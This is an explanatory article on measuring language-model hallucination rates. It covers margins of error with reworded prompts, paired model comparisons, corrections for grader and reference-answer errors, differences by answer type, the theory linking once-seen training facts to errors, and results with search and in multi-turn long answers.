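All these tests can take place in one afternoon, but answers may also change over weeks, because companies update their models, and chatbots with web search find new pages. *DefAn* lists changes over time among the things its current measures can't capture.

For an analysis in August, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Some models gave misinformation both times, so publishing a correction wasn't enough to fix their answers.

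Full Fact then began asking leading models the same questions every day. Its paper *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same" answers, not necessarily identical ones, when a question is repeated or reworded. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, also from Full Fact, reports the first results, from ten weeks of testing with 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People annotated the responses by hand. Models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, but there were a handful of clear consistency failures, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current.

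When a correct answer changes during the test, the evaluator has to store a dated reference answer for each period and measure consistency only within that period. For example, if a benefit rate changes halfway through a ten-week test, a model that keeps giving the old figure is wrong for half the test, yet over the full ten weeks it would score higher on consistency than a model that switches on the right day and is always correct.

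### Why 9,795 prompts aren't 9,795 separate tests

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its builder could have asked, so the measured rate has a margin of error. If *n* responses are independent and a share *p* of them are incorrect, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

*DefAn* has 9,795 public Nobel prompts, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each got 35% of them wrong. The formula gives a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points, which is probably too small because the prompts are 653 questions, each worded 15 ways. A model that doesn't know who won a prize will probably get most of the wordings wrong, so another wording adds less information than a new question would.

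Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-question correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a wrong answer to one wording says nothing about the others, and 1 if a model always gets either all or none of them right. With *m* wordings per question, the variance of the rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The margin grows by the square root of this factor. DefAn doesn't give a value for ρ, so the table shows several:

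| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9,795 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 1,884 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 1,042 | ±2.9 points |
| 1 | 15.0 | 653 | ±3.7 points |

A correlation of 0.6 seems reasonable for facts like these. At that level, a model that gets one wording of a question wrong has a 74% chance of getting another wording wrong, compared with 14% if it got the first one right. The margin of error is then about three times as wide as the simple formula gives.

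The table also shows that rewording questions reduces the margin of error only slightly. Asking each of the 653 questions once would give a margin of ±3.7 points. Using rewordings to ask 15 times as many prompts reduces it only to ±2.9, and even an unlimited number of wordings would leave it at ±2.8. The same number of prompts, each about a different fact, would reduce it to ±0.9. Rewordings are useful for measuring consistency, but writing more questions is a better way to get a more precise rate.

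When the responses are available, the evaluator can calculate the margin of error without guessing ρ. The evaluator finds the hallucination rate for each question, divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of questions, and multiplies the result by 1.96. This works directly when every question has the same number of wordings, as it does here.

The journal version of *DefAn* shows 95% intervals on a chart but doesn't explain how they were calculated, so readers can't tell whether the intervals allow for the 15 wordings.

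#### Larger clusters

Different questions can also be related. DefAn has questions about the stadium, city and attendance of the same World Cup final, and a model that confuses two tournaments may get all three wrong. Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) recommends grouping related questions into clusters and calculating the margin of error from the clusters. On some popular benchmarks, the resulting margin is more than three times as wide as one that treats every question as independent.

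Humanity's First Exam estimates its margin of error with the bootstrap, which Rojas (2026) described in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A program draws 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores usually form the margin of error. Drawing whole families keeps related prompts together. With 136 families, the leading score of 92.4% has a margin of up to about ±4.5 points, so small gaps on the leaderboard may mean little.

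Long-running tests with few questions have the same weakness. A model that answers Full Fact's 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 responses. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 42.4, and the responses are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. Researchers can use the daily repeats to detect when an answer changes, but not to estimate how the model would do on other subjects.

The usual formula can also fail with so few questions. If a model makes no errors on 50 independent questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the usual intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks.

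#### When the list is complete

One objection is that DefAn's Nobel questions aren't really a sample, because the public and hidden sets together cover most of the prizes ever awarded. For someone who only wants to know how a model does on those 653 questions, the only uncertainty is how its answers would vary on another run. With ρ at 0.6, the margin of error from that variation is about ±0.6 points.

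Both margins are valid. The ±0.6 applies to the model's 35% error rate on these particular questions, while the ±2.9 applies when that rate is used as an estimate for similar questions, which is what most readers of a benchmark want.

### Comparing two models

Two models usually answer the same questions, and Miller recommends using this when comparing them. Consider a test of 1,000 questions with one response each:

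| | Model B incorrect | Model B not incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A incorrect | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Model A not incorrect | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Model A's hallucination rate is 20% and model B's is 17%. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on this 3.0-point difference would be ±3.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

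A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question. The models have the same result on 910 questions, which cancel out. On the other 90, A alone is wrong 60 times and B alone 30 times. The margin is

±1.96 × √((b + c) ÷ n² − d² ÷ n)

where *b* and *c* are the two disagreement counts (60 and 30), *n* is 1,000 and *d* is the difference, 0.03. This gives ±1.9 points, so model B's advantage is probably real.

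The gain depends on how similar the models' errors are. In Miller's data, the correlation between leading models' scores on the same questions was often between 0.3 and 0.7. In this example it is about 0.7, so the gain is near the top of what those correlations would give. If the benchmark uses several wordings of each question, the evaluator first averages each model's results over the wordings and then compares the averages, which also accounts for the clustering.

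If two models disagree on 9% of questions, a test needs about 7,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. For a three-point difference, it needs fewer than 800.

### Correcting for grader errors

The margin of error covers chance, but a grader's mistakes can shift the rate however many questions there are. If an evaluator has checked a sample by hand, two figures are enough to correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks incorrect. Specificity is the share of all other responses that it doesn't mark incorrect. The observed rate is then

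observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, it gives:

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 35% | 35.5% |
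| 20% | 19.4% |
| 4% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0% |

The correction hardly matters for a model that is often wrong, but it nearly halves an observed rate of 4%. An observed rate of 1% would give a negative corrected rate, which would mean that the specificity was higher than the hand check suggested or that the observed rate was low by chance.

When the hallucination rate is low, its estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity, which is hard to measure precisely. If people confirm that 200 responses aren't wrong and the grader marked four of them incorrect, the estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% interval runs from about 95% to 99.2%. Over that range, an observed hallucination rate of 4% could correspond to a true rate between zero and 3.4%, while an observed rate of 35% would correspond to a true rate between 33% and 36%.

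The figures may also differ between models. If a grader is more likely to reject long answers, its specificity is lower for a wordy model, so applying the same correction to every model can leave the ranking wrong.

An alternative is to correct the counts directly. In the earlier hand-check example, a grader marked 350 of 1,000 responses incorrect, and people disagreed with 10% of those grades, which leaves 315. They also estimated that 22 of the other responses had the wrong grade, and some or all of those may have been hallucinations. The corrected rate is therefore between 31.5% and 33.7%, and the labels from the hand check would narrow it to one figure.

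### What wrong reference answers do to a low rate

If a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect grader will mark the true answer as a hallucination. A model that always gives the true answer would therefore have a measured hallucination rate of 3% if 3% of the reference answers were wrong, which is roughly the share of faulty questions in the SimpleQA audit.

A model can score below that only by abstaining on some of the faulty questions or giving the same wrong answers as the reference, so a lower score doesn't show that it is more truthful. To get a rate of 1%, it has to do one or the other on at least two thirds of the faulty questions. A model that gives the reference's wrong answer may have learned the mistake from the page that the question writer used, or it may have trained on the benchmark itself.

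An observed rate is therefore consistent with a range of true rates. With a perfect grader and an observed rate of 4%, the model is wrong on between 1.0% and 4.1% of the sound questions, depending on how many of the faulty ones it answered truthfully. Adding more questions would narrow the margin of error but not this range.

Grader and reference errors also add up. Take a model that is always right, a benchmark with 3% wrong references and the grader from the last example:

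- On the 3% of questions with a wrong reference, the grader marks 95% of the true answers incorrect, which adds 2.85 points.
- On the other 97%, it marks 2% of the true answers incorrect, which adds 1.94 points.

The model's measured rate is 4.8% although it has made no mistakes. Another model with a measured rate of 4% could well be worse.

When the hallucination rate is low, a person can look up the facts in every response the grader marked incorrect. At 4%, that is only 40 of 1,000 responses. This check removes false alarms caused by grader mistakes or wrong reference answers. It doesn't find wrong answers that the grader accepted, so the person should also check a random sample of the other 960.

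## What measured rates show about dates, numbers, names and places

*DefAn* reports that language models are much worse at giving specific numbers than at giving people, places and dates. The nine models it tested came out between late 2022 and early 2025, so the figures are now history. The finding still matters, because if it is right, a benchmark with many number questions will produce higher rates than one with few. These are the FCH rates on the public prompts:

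| Domain | Answers | GPT-4o | The other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Australia | numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Math | numbers | 0.62 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| QS Ranking | numbers | 0.55 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| World Organizations | dates | 0.34 | 0.51 to 0.95 |
| Nobel Prize | names | 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Conference Venue | places | 0.09 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| Entertainment | names and dates | 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.68 |
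| Sports | all four types | 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.50 |

For eight of the nine models, the three numeric domains have the three highest rates. But each rate covers a whole domain, and some domains mix several answer types. *DefAn* lists World Organizations among the domains that typically ask for names and places, but the questions in that domain ask when countries joined the United Nations or the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The numeric domains also differ from the others in ways besides answer type, so there are at least four other possible explanations for the gap.

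### Obscure facts

Far more web pages name Oscar winners than give the number of small children in an Australian state. A fair test would use numbers that are as well known as the names, and the Sports domain contains some. Its 154 questions seem to include the attendance at each of 22 World Cup finals. GPT-4o was wrong on 6% of the public Sports prompts and 4% of the hidden ones, or about eight questions. Even if all its errors were about attendance, it gave the right figure for at least 13 of the 22 finals. GPT-4o got essentially none of the census figures right, so it can't be failing on them just because they are large numbers.

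Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2025) provide some evidence on the other side in *LocalBench*. They asked 13 models about US counties, so all the questions were fairly obscure. Some asked for official statistics, such as a county's median household income. Others, which they call narrative questions, came from local news and Reddit discussions. The best models answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly but fewer than 15.5% of the numerical ones. This suggests that numbers are harder even when the places are equally obscure. However, the facts may not be equally obscure, because several websites may discuss a local event while an exact income figure may appear only in a table.

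### Exact matching

Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, show how much of a gap can come from grading. They gave GPT-4o 3,968 Japanese quiz questions and grouped them by the characters in the answer. They graded the responses twice, first requiring an almost exact match and then having GPT-4o accept other ways of writing the same answer.

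| Answer written in | Questions | Correct, exact match | Correct, variants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 141 | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Latin letters | 153 | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| Katakana (mostly loanwords) | 1,835 | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Hiragana or kanji | 1,838 | 84.1% | 93.4% |

With exact matching, numeral answers scored 17.3 percentage points below katakana answers. Accepting variants cut the gap to 4.4 points, which could be due to chance with only 141 numeral questions. Some of the remaining gap may also come from questions that require counting rather than recall, such as how many of the 50 US states have a coastline, which requires knowing whether each state has one.

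Matching probably explains less of the gap in *DefAn*. In the Kobe University example, the closest wrong rank was 334 instead of 386, an error of 13%, which is too large for any sensible tolerance. Matching is more likely to affect the census questions. One sample question asks for the population of Australia in 2001. The census counted about 19.0 million people, while the official estimate of the resident population was about 19.4 million, so a model could give an official figure and still be marked wrong. In SimpleQA Verified, tolerances lowered one model's error rate on number questions by about ten points, and an evaluator could try them on the census responses.

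### Lucky guesses

A model that doesn't know an answer is more likely to guess some kinds of fact than others. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance *g* of being right, its hallucination rate is (1 − k) × (1 − g). Here is the result for a model that knows 40% of the answers and never abstains:

| Question | A guess | Chance of being right | Hallucination rate |
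|---|---|---|---|
| Who won a given men's World Cup? | Brazil | 5 in 22 | 46% |
| What is a person's birthday? | any day of the year | 1 in 365 | 60% |
| What was a region's exact population? | any plausible figure | almost zero | 60% |

The model's knowledge is equal across all three subjects, but its hallucination rate is 14 points lower on World Cup winners. Guessing can therefore account for a moderate gap between names and numbers, but not for the gap between GPT-4o's 3% on film awards and its 100% on the census.

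### Arithmetic

The high rates in the Math domain reflect errors in calculation rather than recall. By *DefAn*'s figures, GPT-4o was the only large commercial model that handled mathematics better than small open ones, although the paper suggests that large commercial models did so in general. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were wrong on 98% and 99% of the public prompts, while two small open models, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, were wrong on 82% and 92%.

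University ranks are the only numeric domain left after excluding Math and a census domain that no model could answer at all, so the evidence for a general conclusion about numbers is weak.

### Two checks on GPT-4o

The journal version of *DefAn* includes two small experiments on the causes. In the first, GPT-4o answered questions about QS university ranks, and about 20% of its answers were wrong for 2022 and 2023, compared with 65% for 2024. The answer type and source were the same each year, so error rates on one kind of number can vary greatly with the year. GPT-4o could also recall many of the ranks, and its 20% error rate for the two earlier years is lower than its 34% on the public questions about joining dates.

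The check is weaker evidence about the cause. *DefAn* attributes the errors to the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. But QS published its 2024 ranking in June 2023, and OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cut-off for the original GPT-4o, so the training data could have included the ranking, though probably in fewer copies than older rankings. QS also changed its method for 2024, so a model that repeated the previous year's rank would have been wrong more often than usual.

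The yearly figures are also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's overall rate of 55% on the public ranking prompts. That average would require 78% of the prompts to come from 2024. A smaller or different sample would explain the mismatch, but *DefAn* doesn't state how many questions the check used.

The second check uses 125 questions adapted from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o got 46% of them wrong, with a margin of error of about 9 points. *DefAn* takes this as evidence that models struggle with numbers even from sources they have trained on. The result does show that training on Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a right answer, but to show that numbers are the problem, the check would need comparison questions about names and places from the same articles. SQuAD's writers also wrote their questions for people who could see the passage. The researchers added context, but some questions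 may still have been unclear.

### Newer results by answer type

*FactNet* (2026), a very large multilingual collection of facts, gives a different ranking. In its test of GPT-4o on English facts, dates and relations between entities, rather than numbers, had the highest error rates. The grader allowed for different date formats, units and names, so formatting probably affected the results less than it would in a test with exact matching.

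Of the wrong answers, 34% confused related entities with similar names, 28% gave one date instead of another (such as a death date instead of a birth date) and 24% distorted a value. Because these percentages are shares of the wrong answers, they don't show how often the answers to each type of question were wrong. Even if 28 of 100 wrong answers involve dates, the error rate on date questions could still be low if the test has many date questions.

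*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) is limited by the same problem. It contains 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, with answers from one model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. Experts found a hallucination in 44.7% of the answers and marked 2,419 separate errors. The error labels include date, numeric, entity and location, which seem to match the four answer types, but the paper reports shares only for broader groups. The group containing these four labels and four others makes up 58.9% of the errors.

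Even a full count of each label wouldn't give a rate by answer type, because the labels describe the error rather than the question. For example, one question asks for the name of the Quran chapter that has two places for prostration. The model named the right chapter but made a numeric error, giving one of the verses as 29 instead of 77.

A better test would include several kinds of question about the same subjects, such as the architect, city, year of completion and height of each of 500 buildings. The evaluator would compare answers only where the facts appear about equally often online, and publish results for the number questions at several tolerances. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that models have done worse on number questions in several benchmarks, but that the obscurity of the facts and the way answers are graded explain an unknown part of the difference.

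### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation in which the type of answer hardly matters. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The explanation applies to base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. They conclude that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

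The proof makes four main assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from equally likely options and independently of the other questions.
- The training text contains no errors. It either gives the right answer or says "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text.

Let *N* be the number of training examples, and *s* the share of them that are the only example to answer their question. Let *E* be the smallest number of wrong options for any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

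error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the probability that the model and the training text give to answers the model rates above a threshold. Ordinary base training tends to keep δ small.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday examples are about people who appear only once, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. When asked about these people, a base model imitates text that usually states a date, so it states one too and is almost always wrong.

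With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the formula gives:

| Birthday examples in training | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | no useful limit |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

So "at least 20%" is a good approximation only when the number of examples is very large. Kalai and colleagues also prove that this lower bound can't be much higher than 20%, since a calibrated model with 100 million examples can get its error rate down to about 20.1%.

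In the formula, *s* is a share of examples, not of people. Suppose 1,000 examples cover ten celebrities 60 times each, 100 people twice each and 200 people once. Then *s* is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 65% of the people appear only once. A benchmark with the same number of questions about each of the 310 people breaks the fourth assumption, because obscure people make up a much larger share of its questions than of the training text. The hallucination rate on that benchmark could be well above 20%.

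The type of answer affects the formula only through *E*. The term 2/E is about half a percentage point for birthdays, almost zero for exact populations and about ten points for a choice of 20 cities, because a lucky guess is more likely when there are fewer options. Otherwise, the result depends on how often the fact appears. That fits GPT-4o's success with World Cup attendances and its failure with census figures, though neither result tests the theory directly. Some of these facts also aren't arbitrary, since a university's rank in one year is a good clue to its rank in the next.

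Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version that did not include questions or abstentions. They found no statistical reason for base training to cause errors on arithmetic or on facts that tend to appear more than once. The errors in DefAn's Math domain therefore need another explanation, such as the model being poor at calculation.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varying how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, also rose. In their experiments with larger language models, repeating as little as 5% of the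 training examples made the models less calibrated and cut hallucinations by up to 40%.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished chatbot, because further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which increases δ and so removes the limit. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and abstained on everything else, would never hallucinate.

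### With a search tool

The rates so far are for answers from memory, but many chatbots can search the web. Search removes most of the errors on short questions. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results with search on SimpleQA Verified, and *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5-thinking with search on the original SimpleQA. Since about 3% of the original SimpleQA questions are faulty, that score leaves little room for improvement.

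Search works unusually well on these benchmarks because their writers chose facts that a web page states outright. The county questions in LocalBench often depend on small newsletters, forum threads or scattered official reports. Gao and colleagues found that search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini on these questions by 13.6% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%. A hallucination rate measured without search is therefore a poor estimate for a chatbot that uses it. Even a rate measured with search may be too low for local facts if the test used facts that are easy to find.

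### Long answers over several turns

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests long answers in conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for each factual claim.

In the first three subjects, a grader takes up to five claims from each response and looks up the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. In coding, the grader checks the whole response for packages and functions that don't exist. These are the results from February 2026 for the two models tested both with and without search, which newer models have since replaced:

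| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| **Average** | **60.0%** | **30.2%** | **53.8%** | **38.2%** |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but almost a third of its claims or responses still failed. In the research questions, search cut wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% of Opus's claims, but unsupported content fell only to 29.5%. Models often cited a real paper for something it doesn't contain.

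These figures are not comparable with DefAn's or SimpleQA's, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination here and the average combines claim-level rates with a response-level rate for coding. The grader is also less reliable than those for short answers. In a check of about 120 claims, its judgements about content matched people's 87.9% of the time.

Errors also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first response reappeared later. With each turn, hallucination rates rose in the subjects that required citations but fell in coding, probably because the follow-up coding questions were narrower.

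Length alone doesn't explain the high rates. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without search. In the Arabic data from Bekhouche and colleagues, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 20.2% at five words or fewer to 59.3% at 16 to 30 words, but was slightly lower, at 56.1%, for responses of more than 60 words. Longer answers contain more claims, but harder questions may also get longer answers.

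### Do short-answer rates predict long-answer errors?

The most direct test would correlate the two error rates across many models. The closest evidence in the work discussed here compares answers to the same questions in different formats. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* compares answers when the same facts are requested separately and within longer requests, and finds that they often disagree. *DefAn* cites a 2024 study, *Can Multiple-Choice Questions Really Be Useful in Detecting the Abilities of LLMs?*, that found a low correlation between multiple-choice and long answers to the same questions.

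A rough comparison across models is possible for three that appear in both SimpleQA Verified and HalluHard, all without search:

| Model | SimpleQA Verified, over all questions | SimpleQA Verified, over attempted questions | HalluHard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 46.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.1% | 57.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.0% | 75.8% | 85.1% |

The rate over attempted questions ranks the models in the same order as HalluHard. The rate over all questions ranks GPT-5 last, although it does best on long answers. This is only weak evidence, because three models from one family would match in order by chance one time in six, and their reasoning settings may have differed between the tests.

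There is a plausible reason for the pattern, though. GPT-5 mini and nano have lower rates over all short questions because they abstain on more than half of them. They may abstain less often in long, open-ended answers, as Fan and colleagues found that models generally do. Someone choosing a model to write long reports should therefore give more weight to the rate over attempted questions, and preferably test the model on a sample of those reports.
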